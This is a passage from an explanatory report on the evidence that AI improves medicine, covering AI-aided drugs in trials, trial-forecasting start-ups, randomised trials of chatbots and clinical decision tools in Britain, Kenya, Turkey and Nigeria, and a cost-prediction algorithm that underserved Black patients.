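In a randomised Phase II trial published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, 71 patients took either the drug, on one of three dosing schedules, or a placebo for 12 weeks. Patients on the highest daily dose could on average force out about 98 millilitres more air in a breath than at the start, while those on placebo lost about 20 millilitres. But each group had fewer than 20 patients, 16 people dropped out, and the trial was too short to tell whether the benefit lasts. The researchers called the results encouraging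 and worth further study, and Phase III began in July 2026.

People at Insilico chose the disease, and lung specialists had already established how to measure success, using the same breathing test in trials of earlier drugs. But AI chose the mechanism for the drug to act on, which is an important part of the framing. If Phase III succeeds, rentosertib will be direct evidence, though only from a single case, that AI can find a mechanism that matters in patients.

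### Zasocitinib: a better molecule for a known target

Zasocitinib is closer to the market, but AI played a smaller part in its development. Takeda, a Japanese drug company, has applied for US approval to sell it for plaque psoriasis, in which the immune system causes scaly patches of skin. The drug blocks an enzyme called TYK2. Andy Plump, Takeda's head of research, told Reuters that scientists identified TYK2 by analysing human genetics and used machine learning to optimise and "polish" the structure of the pill (Beasley, *AI companies run virtual human drug trials*, 2026).

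In an earlier 12-week Phase II trial of 259 patients, published in *JAMA Dermatology* in 2024, 68 per cent of those taking 15 milligrams a day improved by at least three quarters on the standard psoriasis score, compared with 6 per cent on placebo.

By then doctors already knew that blocking TYK2 helps people with psoriasis, because the FDA had approved another TYK2 blocker, deucravacitinib, in 2022. Geneticists had found the target, another company had confirmed it in patients, and dermatologists had a standard way to score the disease. Approval of zasocitinib would be good evidence that computers can help improve a molecule when people have framed the problem well, but almost no evidence that AI can find new mechanisms.

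### A cancer vaccine that AI helps to design for each patient

The most important result so far is for a vaccine that Moderna and Merck make separately for each patient. Laboratories sequence DNA from the patient's tumour and healthy tissue to find mutations that only the tumour has. Algorithms, including machine learning, then rank the mutations by how likely the immune system is to recognise them. Moderna encodes up to 34 of the mutations in a strand of messenger RNA, which trains the immune system to attack cells that carry them.

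The Phase III trial enrolled 1,137 people who were at high risk of relapse after surgeons had completely removed their melanoma tumours. In August 2026 the companies announced that adding the vaccine to Keytruda, an existing immunotherapy, had delayed both recurrence of any kind and spread to distant parts of the body. They did not say how large the effect was, and they are still following patients to see whether the vaccine helps them live longer. In an earlier trial of 157 patients, the vaccine had reduced the risk of recurrence or death by 44 per cent.

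The result is good evidence that the whole treatment works, but nobody can tell how much of the benefit came from the algorithm because, as DeepTech points out, no group in the trial received a vaccine whose mutations researchers had picked some other way. The machine learning is also older than the current AI boom. Transformer says laboratory work on the vaccine began years before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and calls it a "huge stretch" to present the result as AI discovering cancer vaccines.

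Scientists had worked out that tumour mutations could serve as targets, and they chose the cancer, the companion drug and the endpoints. They used the algorithm for a narrow problem that has to be solved again for each patient. AI may often help medicine in this way, which is valuable even though it is not much like having a virtual biologist.

### Approvals and first trials by December 2026

In August 2026, Transformer reported that no drug labelled as AI-discovered had reached the market. Zasocitinib is under review, rentosertib is in Phase III, and the cancer vaccine has succeeded in a Phase III trial but is not approved. Generate:Biomedicines, another company that designs drugs with AI, has taken its leading drug into Phase III, according to Patsnap.

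Hassabis's company, Isomorphic Labs, is well funded but has little clinical evidence. It raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, partly to move drugs towards human trials (Giani, 2026, *The Oncology Advantage*), and a larger amount in November. The company aimed to start its first trials in late 2026, according to Dubach's *AI can now design drugs in seconds*. As of early December, there is no public confirmation that any has begun.

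Drug companies can adopt AI without waiting for such trials. Ellis-Taitt (2026) observes in *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers* that the early gains for AI companies' partners don't depend on trial results, so large drug firms can act on them first. AI may therefore become standard in drug research well before anyone knows whether it produces better drugs.

### An AI system that designs proteins

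The drugs in late trials come from older AI, so they are weak evidence about the models of 2026. Anthropic published a more current experiment in August. Researchers chose 16 proteins and asked Claude to design new proteins that would attach to them. Working for 24 to 48 hours at a time, Claude read papers and databases, picked where each new protein should attach, ran publicly available design programs and revised its approach based on the computed results.

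An outside laboratory made and tested 1,320 of the designs, and 354 of them (about 27 per cent) attached to their targets. Fifteen of the 16 proteins gave usable measurements, and Claude produced at least one working design for 14 of those 15. On some targets, its success rate was higher than with Anthropic's previous standard process.

Claude made decisions here that a specialist would normally make, such as where the small proteins should attach and which tools to use. People still chose the target proteins and decided that attachment would count as success. Anthropic itself said that the small proteins are not drugs in the usual sense and that attachment is only the first step.

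*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a review led by the chemist Andreas Bender, separates finding a ligand, a molecule that attaches to a protein, from finding a drug. A ligand search involves only some of the properties that a drug needs. The experiment is strong evidence that AI can now run much of a ligand search by itself. Researchers had already become very good at finding ligands during the decades of Eroom's law.

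### Simulated trials

Some companies are trying to predict the results of trials, which would address the more expensive problem. BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen, uses DNA data to simulate patients who meet a trial's entry requirements, then runs a model of the drug on them. In July 2026 it gave Reuters its forecasts for several prominent trials before the results were known. Beasley reported that by October, five of six had been correct.

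BioinvestGPT correctly predicted that del-desiran, a Novartis drug for a rare type of muscular dystrophy, would show no significant benefit. Novartis's chief executive had predicted peak sales of $5 billion a year, and the company lost $30 billion in market value when the trial failed. BioinvestGPT also correctly predicted success for the Moderna and Merck vaccine.

BioinvestGPT's one wrong forecast was for pelacarsen, another Novartis drug, which lowers a cholesterol-carrying particle in the blood. It predicted that the trial would succeed, but the drug did not reduce major heart attacks and strokes. Bragi Lovetrue, a co-founder, said "we got the mechanism wrong" because the simulation had left out inherited differences in the size of the particle. He may be right, but a company can nearly always find a reason for a wrong forecast afterwards.

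BioinvestGPT's forecasts were shared in advance, so it could not have learned the results in training, but six forecasts are too few to judge it by. Four of the six trials had disappointing results, so someone who predicted disappointment every time would have been right about four. Showing that a system is right 80 per cent of the time rather than 60 per cent would take about 40 forecasts. BioinvestGPT has made other forecasts, including that zasocitinib will fail in Phase II trials for two bowel diseases. Plump, who has "immense confidence" in the drug's mechanism, does not think AI is close to making definitive predictions.

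Even an imperfect simulator could save a lot of money. Suppose that 28 of every 100 drugs entering Phase II would pass, and that a simulator correctly identifies 80 per cent of the successes and 80 per cent of the failures. A company that tested only the predicted successes would run about 37 trials instead of 100, and about 22 of them would succeed. The pass rate would rise from 28 to about 60 per cent, but the company would drop about six drugs that would have passed.

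Those six might be the most original. Diana Gallagher of Biogen, whose lupus drug BioinvestGPT predicts will fail, pointed out that regilators have approved only two biologic drugs for lupus, so an algorithm that learns from history may tend to predict failure. The same bias could affect predictions for any disease without a good treatment, where patients most need someone to risk developing a new drug.

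Companies may also ignore a warning that arrives late. Owl Posting's *Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI* argues that executives have little use for new doubts once trials are under way. Checking a risk costs money, excluding vulnerable patients shrinks the market, and abandoning the drug means explaining the loss to investors. The essay is deliberately one-sided and draws on conversations with only five people, but it gives a good reason to run simulations before a company commits to a trial. A McKinsey partner told Beasley that drug companies are so far only "dipping their toes" into such modelling.

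### More candidates for the same trials

Bruce Booth, a venture capitalist who believes in AI for biology, argued in October 2026 that AI will at first make the drug industry less productive. As Pearlman describes the essay, Booth expects AI to let small teams design molecules that once required large research departments. Most of the new candidates will act on familiar targets, because the models work best close to their training data. Booth counts more than 100 programmes worldwide for each of the eight most popular targets. He expects shortages of safety testing, manufacturing capacity and trial patients for the next three to five years, and perhaps an improvement after that.

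Independent figures support the claim that drug developers crowd around the same targets. According to L.E.K. Consulting's *Is Biopharma Doing Enough to Advance Novel Targets* (2026), 37 targets, about 2 per cent of those under active research, account for roughly a quarter of all drugs in development. Trials could run short of patients, since a hundred Phase II trials of average size need 23,500 people, and many of those trials would need the same patients.

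It is less clear that AI is to blame for the crowding. L.E.K. Consulting attributes it to the risk of working on unproven targets, which would exist without AI. Scannell describes similar crowding in cancer research, where high US prices attracted so much money that too many companies are pursuing the same few targets. AI makes it cheaper to pursue targets that were already crowded.

Booth's historical comparison is also imperfect. He cites a 2001 report from Lehman Brothers and McKinsey, which predicted that the human genome would give the industry a glut of unproven targets and so raise failure rates. Booth himself predicts too many drugs for proven targets. Those drugs should fail less often for biological reasons but may add little to existing treatments. He acknowledges that patients could benefit if the best of many similar drugs wins, but his main concern is the return on investment,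 which can fall while patients do better.

The overload would also be much smaller if companies used AI to reject weak candidates as well as to create new ones. Most of the money now goes to creating them. McKinsey found that investment in AI drug discovery reached $8.4 billion in 2025, more than double the 2023 figure. The investment was concentrated on work the technology already does well, such as molecule design, and much less went to the industry's main bottlenecks, such as proving that a drug works.

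Bender and his co-authors reached a similar conclusion by modelling equal improvements in speed, cost and success at each stage. Co-author David Shaywitz reports in *AI in Drug R&D* (Timmerman Report, 2026) that better success rates around Phase II had the greatest effect, while much AI work happens considerably earlier. Primack and Rychlewski's *AI is not yet driving drug development* (2026) notes that the review calls AI's clinical impact so far "disappointingly limited".

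Investors may have good reasons for funding molecule design. A company can patent a new molecule, but if it pays for a better way of predicting which drugs work, competitors can copy the targets it finds as soon as early trial results become public. Money spent on molecule design may improve the quality of drug candidates as well as their number. Still, the pattern is evidence against the idea that capable AI will be applied to the most important problem without deliberate direction. So far, companies have mostly applied it where data are plentiful and results are easy to own.

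### How long better evidence will take

A drug that a company began designing with the best models of late 2026 could not have trial results yet. Phase I and Phase II together take a little over five years at the average lengths given earlier. If AI cut the laboratory stage to one year, the first evidence of whether such drugs help patients more often would arrive in about 2033. A very large effect could show up sooner, particularly in a disease that progresses quickly.

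Researchers would need results for roughly 115 drugs to confirm that AI had raised the Phase II pass rate from 28 to 40 per cent. That is almost as many as all the AI-enabled treatments that had entered human trials by the 2026 count, and only eight of those treatments had finished Phase II.

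## Randomised trials with patients, clinicians and students

Trials of AI assistants produce results much faster than trials of drugs. Researchers can give an assistant to several hundred people and learn within weeks whether they do better with it.

Three scores matter in such a trial: how well people do alone, how well the model does alone, and how well people do with the model. A company that announces its model has passed a medical exam is reporting the second score. The benefit to people is the difference between their scores with and without the model.

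Researchers can measure that difference by deciding at random who gets the assistant. People who choose to use AI, like the scientists who adopted AlphaFold, may differ from those who don't in ways that affect their results. Random assignment tends to even out such differences, so if one group does clearly better, the assistant is the likely reason.

A review of studies that evaluated language models for health care found that only 5 per cent used real patient data, according to Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the magazine that researchers rely on medical exams because they are the easiest tests to get.

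### Members of the public with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in early 2026, gives the clearest example of a gap between what a model knows and what people gain from using it. Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine they had fallen ill at home. Three doctors had written ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they thought might be responsible.

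The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
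| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while chatting with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group named a relevant condition in nearly half of their answers, and their odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action.

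The table shows that the right answer got lost in two places. In some conversations it never came up, often because the participant had left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant who reported severe stomach pains but not where they were or how often they came. The chatbot suggested indigestion, but the missing details would probably have pointed to gallstones.

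Even when the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, participants often failed to pick it out. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of which were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7 per cent were correct, so participants did little better than they would have by picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

The models also made mistakes. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, and a chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. For a patient, getting to hospital in time usually matters more than naming the condition. Yet even when given the full scenario, the models chose the right course of action only 56 per cent of the time. Part of the disappointing result therefore came from model error, which a better model could reduce.

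The scenarios were also artificial, with participants earning £2.25 for pretending to be ill. Ethan Goh, who leads a Stanford University group that evaluates medical AI, told The Star that people might talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. They might describe real pain in more detail, or panic and describe it worse.

Tests without human participants would not have predicted the result. Bean and colleagues tested the models on exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80 per cent while the people using it scored below 20 per cent. They also replaced the participants with patients simulated by a language model. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61 per cent of the time, but they did well on different scenarios from the human participants.

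### Taking the history

The models did so well alone partly because doctors had already picked out the relevant symptoms for the written scenarios and left out most of what doesn't matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a patient's first complaint and such a tidy case the "preformulation gap". Doctors close this gap by taking a history, which is a form of problem framing and a large part of diagnosis. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis that doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

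An AI system can also ask the questions itself. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Tu and colleagues had actors play patients in 159 scenarios and consult either a primary care doctor or a Google model trained for medical conversations, without knowing which. The model's first choice of diagnosis was right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for the doctors. The doctors were at a disadvantage because they weren't used to consulting by text chat. Actors may also be easier to interview than sick people, because they have a script to answer from. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested Google's system with 100 real patients before their clinic visits, but had no comparison group.

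Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models they tested are now old. OpenAI told The Star that the models behind ChatGPT had become much better at health questions and were about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. If so, users should tell the model more of the symptoms they would otherwise leave out. But these are the company's own figures, and they measure how the models behave rather than how much users benefit.

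A later product, OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, still had trouble judging how urgent a case was. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test in which the product recommended too little urgency in 51.6 per cent of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8 per cent of cases that people could have managed at home. The test used written cases, so it did not measure how users would react to the advice.

*The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial by Huazhong University of Science and Technology, could give a better answer. It compared search engines with two newer Chinese models, DeepSeek v3 and r1, among 6,360 members of the public. The registry lists the trial as completed but gives no results.

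### Doctors with an assistant

Doctors know which symptoms matter and can judge a list of possible diagnoses, so they should get more out of a model than the public does. In an early trial, Goh and colleagues (2024) tested 50 doctors on six written cases. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

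*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists this trial with seven later studies. Only two of the seven, both from 2025, report doctors' results both with and without AI. In one, Goh and colleagues asked 92 doctors how they would manage five patients. In the other, McDuff and colleagues gave 20 doctors difficult published cases and checked whether the correct diagnosis was among their top ten. The last column below gives the share of the gap between unassisted doctors and the model that assisted doctors closed.

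| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of the lead gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024: diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025: hard diagnoses | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025: management | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |

These shares are rough, especially the last, because the model led by only eight points. Still, the two later trials are more encouraging than the first. An assistant may help more with management than with diagnosis, because a doctor can add a forgotten test to a plan without abandoning a favoured diagnosis. However, the doctors who used GPT-4 for management took longer over their cases.

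According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Everett and colleagues ran a trial in 2026 in which some doctors saw an AI model's opinion before forming their own and others saw it afterwards. Both groups diagnosed better than doctors with the usual resources, but neither clearly beat the model alone.

Part of the difficulty is knowing when to trust the model. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared 46 doctors' answers with and without a model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent with help. When a doctor was wrong and the model was right, the doctor switched to the correct answer 64 per cent of the time. Citations that doctors thought supported the model's answer made them more trusting, but no better at telling good advice from bad. With such a citation, doctors accepted correct advice 77 per cent of the time, compared with 34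 per cent without one, but resisted wrong advice 35 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent.

On these figures, when a doctor and a model disagree and one of them is right, the extra trust that comes with citations improves the doctor's final answers if the model is right in more than 57 per cent of cases. This is one way a better model could help even if doctors' judgement of its advice stayed the same. But the study did not assign citations at random, and doctors may have found better support for more plausible answers.

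The other five studies on the *Nature Medicine* list compare AI with doctors instead of giving AI to them. The models usually outperform the doctors, sometimes by a lot. In a 2026 study in *Science* by Brodeur and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 scored 89 per cent for managing patients, compared with 34 per cent for doctors. This is good evidence that o1 is capable, but it doesn't show that patients would do better if their doctors had it.

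### A second pair of eyes in Nairobi

The most informative trials took place in working clinics. Penda Health, a company with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult, which sends the notes from each visit to GPT-4o and flags possible mistakes. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how one of them, Vyonne Njeri, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and stuffy nose had a cold until the tool prompted her to check his heart. She heard a whoosh, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

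The first version of Penda's tool, from early 2024, ran only when an officer clicked a button. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that officers used it in only about 60 per cent of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda redesigned the tool to check every visit automatically. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell offers advice, and a red warning opens a window that the officer has to acknowledge.

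Much of the redesign concerned timing. Penda first planned to run the check when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had usually explained the treatment and found it awkward to change. The tool now checks each part of the notes as soon as the officer moves on to the next. Penda chose GPT-4o over slower reasoning models because even good advice was no use if it arrived late.

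From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its officers. The study covered 39,849 visits. Independent doctors rated the notes from 5,666 of them without knowing which officers had the tool. In February, officers had the tool and some initial training. From March, Penda added coaching. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained how they used the tool, and managers showed officers how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their peers. Engineers had also fixed a fault that made the advice slow to appear.

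| Type of error | Reduction in February | Reduction in March and April |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Ordering tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (could be chance) | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% (could be chance) | 12.7% |

After coaching began, the raters found treatment errors in about 49 of every 100 visits with the tool and about 57 of every 100 without it. At the start, 35 to 40 per cent of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red warning. That share fell to 20 per cent among officers with the tool. It stayed at about 40 per cent among officers without it, who were not shown the warnings they would have received.

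GPT-4o was the model throughout, so the improvement after February came from something else. Coaching, faster responses and a month of practice are all plausible causes. The evidence for an improvement is weaker than it appears in the table, because the uncertainty ranges for the two periods overlap and errors in ordering tests did not follow the same pattern.

A bigger worry is that the raters saw only the notes. A tool that keeps prompting for missing details will produce fuller notes, which look like better care even if the patient gets the same treatment. The largest reduction was in history-taking errors, the errors most likely to reflect what an officer wrote down. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8 per cent of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and most patients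 did not answer the call.

OpenAI paid for the study, several of its employees are co-authors, and it chose the doctors who rated the notes. Its employees had an interest in a good result, so it is striking that they and their Penda co-authors write that the biggest bottleneck in health AI is "no longer better models" but putting models into use.

### Did Penda's patients recover more often?

Researchers in Kenya and Britain led a second trial, funded by the Gates Foundation, which began four days after the first ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, such as death or persistent symptoms.

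Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0 per cent). After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23 per cent, with an uncertainty range from a 45 per cent reduction to an 8 per cent increase. Adjustment is reasonable because the clinics contributed very unequal numbers of patients to the two groups. But the result is weak evidence of benefit because its direction depends on the adjustment.

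The tool did improve the notes again. Expert reviewers were considerably more likely to judge the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when officers had AI than when they didn't. Antibiotic costs fell by about 15 cents per patient, while using the model cost 4 cents per patient. But the tool made no clear difference to whether feverish patients got the right antibiotics, or to the diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition.

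Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit to patients is probably modest. Their estimates range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Since only about 20 in 1,000 patients had a failure in the first place, the trial doesn't rule out a worthwhile improvement. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the officer does, so it is hard to show that better decisions improve their health.

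The second trial added no coaching or incentives, and officers often disregarded the tool. Reviewers rated 92 per cent of 1,000 red warnings as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only about 20 per cent of these cases and partly in another 57 per cent. The reviewers thought most of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were not justified. A better model could have made a few more warnings correct, but it could not have helped with the many correct ones that officers did not fully act on.

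The trial may understate what the tool can do. Penda already had regular audits and feedback, and some officers in the control group may have learned from the tool during the earlier study. Several years before, Penda had introduced a simpler system of fixed rules for common conditions, which, together with other quality measures, raised compliance with national guidelines from 40 to over 90 per cent within a year. A clinic without these measures might gain more from AI, or might lack the computers and managers needed to use it.

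Jonathan Chen, a doctor and data scientist at Stanford who was not involved in the trial, told Michigan Public that AI might help more people get care at all, by saving health workers time or talking to patients directly. This is the use he is most hopeful about, but the trial did not test it. Someone who would otherwise see no clinician could gain more from a chatbot than a patient whose clinician uses one for a second opinion.

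### Mathematics students and two versions of GPT-4

Trials in education can test the effect of design more directly, because researchers can give two groups the same model in different forms. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues did this with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. During four practice sessions, some pupils used GPT-4 through an interface much like ordinary ChatGPT, some used a tutoring version of the same model, and the rest had only their books and notes. The tutoring version had instructions to give hints without revealing the answer, and teachers had supplied it with the solution to each problem and advice about common mistakes.

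| Group | Score in practice, compared with no AI | Score in a later exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | no significant difference |

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot often just asked for the answer, so they got through the practice problems without learning how to solve them. They did not realise that this had hurt their learning. The chatbot would have looked like a success if judged by practice scores, which were only a proxy for learning.

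The two versions differed in accuracy as well as teaching style. GPT-4 was wrong on about half of the problems when it worked without the teachers' solutions, which only the tutoring version was given. Today's models rarely fail at high school mathematics, which removes that problem. But a model that is always right makes it even easier for pupils to copy answers, so greater capability would not by itself prevent the harm. The tutoring version avoided the harm, but pupils who used it did no better in the exam than pupils who had no AI.

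### An English course in Nigeria

A World Bank trial had a better result. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) describes a six-week after-school programme in Benin City, Nigeria, where secondary school students practised English with Microsoft Copilot, which also ran on GPT-4. The students met twice a week in computer rooms, where teachers gave them starting prompts and guided the sessions.

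Students who received a place in the programme scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than students who did not, enough to move a student in the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. The gain on the whole test was 0.31 standard deviations, but the test also covered AI and computer skills, which the programme taught and ordinary lessons mostly did not. De Simone and colleagues equate the gains with one and a half to two years of normal schooling, which sounds more impressive than it is because students in similar school systems typically learn very little in a year.

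The trial is good evidence that the whole programme works, but it cannot show how much the model contributed. The comparison group had no after-school lessons, so the students with AI also had extra hours of English, a teacher and a computer room. A third group with the same hours and teachers but no AI would have separated the effect of the AI from that of the extra lessons. The trial still gives a school system most of what it needs to decide whether to pay for the programme.

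### Advice for small businesses in Kenya

Running a business is less well defined than learning English or diagnosing an infection, because an owner has to decide what the problem is before asking for help. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis and colleagues studied 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. For five months, a randomly chosen group could ask a GPT-4 mentor for advice over WhatsApp, while the others received a standard business guide.

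On average, the adviser made no difference to revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial gained a little over 15 per cent, while those doing badly were about 8 per cent worse off than similar owners with the guide. Results for parts of a sample are less reliable than the overall result, but this pattern is important because the adviser seemed to harm the owners who most needed help.

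The reason is not clear. An early version of the paper suggested that struggling owners asked about harder problems. They may also have been worse at telling good advice from bad, or unable to afford to act on it. In Nigeria, too, students who started with better marks gained more, although weaker students also benefited. The Nigerian students had a teacher in the room and worked on questions from a syllabus, while the Kenyan owners had to decide for themselves what to ask.

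### What came from the model and what came from its use

The effects in these trials can't be divided neatly between the model and everything around it. Penda's coaches would have had nothing to coach without the warnings, and the warnings did much less when officers ignored them. The model and the workflow are complements, as in the economic models of research, so assigning each a percentage of the benefit makes little sense. It is more useful to ask what happens when one changes and the other stays the same.

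Bastani and colleagues tested two designs with the same model, and only one harmed learning. At Penda, the model also stayed the same, while the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4.3 to 12.7 per cent. If that increase is real, about two thirds of the final effect appeared only after Penda added coaching and made the tool faster.

Bean and colleagues instead changed the model and kept the task the same. Given the full scenario, GPT-4o chose the right course of action 16 percentage points more often than Llama 3, yet people who used either model did no better than the control group. This shows that users can fail to benefit from a real difference in capability. Today's models might still help, because a 16-point advantage is small compared with the progress of the past two years.

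As models improve, the gap between a model's score alone and the score of a person using it could easily grow. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7 per cent for managing patients in the 2025 trial, and o1 scored 89 per cent for the same kind of task a year later. Doctors would have had to more than double their scores to keep up. If doctors with o1 scored 60 per cent instead of 43, the gap would be much wider than before, but patients would still benefit.

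Better models could also do some of the work that now falls to the people using and deploying them. A model that asked good questions would recover some of the symptoms that Bean's participants left out, and one that gave a single clear recommendation would spare them from choosing between several conditions. With faster models, Penda would not have to compromise between speed and reasoning. Other obstacles depend less on the model. A pupil who wants to finish homework quickly has a reason to turn off the tutoring version, and a clinical officer who sees five or six patients an hour may skip a correct warning because there is no time to act on it.

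A trial could settle much of this by testing an older and a newer model, each in a basic and a carefully designed workflow. If the newer model helped people as much in the basic workflow as in the designed one, the case for deliberate design would be weaker. Penda could run such a trial fairly easily because Korom and colleagues built AI Consult so that another model can replace GPT-4o. To learn whether patients recover more often, Penda would still need far more of them than the 9,691 who took part in 2025.

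## Choosing the right target

Pupils in the Turkish trial who practised with an ordinary chatbot seemed to be doing well until they sat an exam without it. Bastani and colleagues had planned that exam in advance, but many organisations plan no such check on their own AI systems. They judge a system by how well it hits its target, the quantity they built it to predict or improve. If the target is a poor proxy for what people need, the system can score well for years while doing harm.

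### An algorithm that predicted costs

US health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments with their doctors. Places are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use software to decide who should get one. Such software scores about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one of the most widely used products.

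Outside researchers can rarely examine commercial software, but this team had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict the cost of their care in the following year. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3 per cent, and asked doctors to consider anyone in the top 45 per cent.

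Cost was a poor proxy for need, because Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3 per cent. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern, so the gap does not just reflect how doctors record diagnoses. At any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, higher blood pressure, worse kidney function and more anaemia.

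Yet the algorithm predicted costs well for both groups. Among patients with scores in the top 5 per cent, care in the following year cost $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But an untreated illness adds nothing to that year's costs, and the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap, including difficulty getting time off work or transport to a clinic, distrust of doctors, and discrimination.

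### Why better predictions would not have helped

Suppose, for simplicity, that cost depends only on how ill a patient is and on this spending gap. Let f(h) be the cost of caring for a White patient with h chronic illnesses, so that an equally ill Black patient costs f(h) − $1,801. A perfect predictor of cost gives a Black patient and a White patient the same score when

f(h for the Black patient) − $1,801 = f(h for the White patient)

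Cost rises with illness, so the Black patient has to be sicker to get the same score. The equation contains no prediction error, so a more accurate predictor cannot close the gap. A less accurate one would sometimes rank a sicker but cheaper patient first by accident, and improving it would make that happen less often.

Extra data could even make matters worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to this case to examine how the choice of inputs matters when the target is biased. If the model were also given each patient's distance from the nearest clinic, its cost predictions would improve, because people who live far away see doctors less often. But it would also rank those people lower, although they are no healthier than anyone else.

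Changing the target made a difference. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new predictors on the same data in the same way, each with a different target, and looked at the patients with the top 3 per cent of scores.

| Target | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic illnesses in this group | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
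| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Anyone who judged these predictors by how well they found expensive patients, which was the usual test, would choose the first. The Society of Actuaries, for example, compared the ten most widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost.

In the same study, Obermeyer and colleagues report a larger figure from a simulation. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill, which raised the Black share of the group above the cut-off from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The increase shows how large the disparity was, but no retrained algorithm achieved it.

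The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost and kept everything else the same. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. This result shows a change in who would get help, but not whether those patients became healthier.

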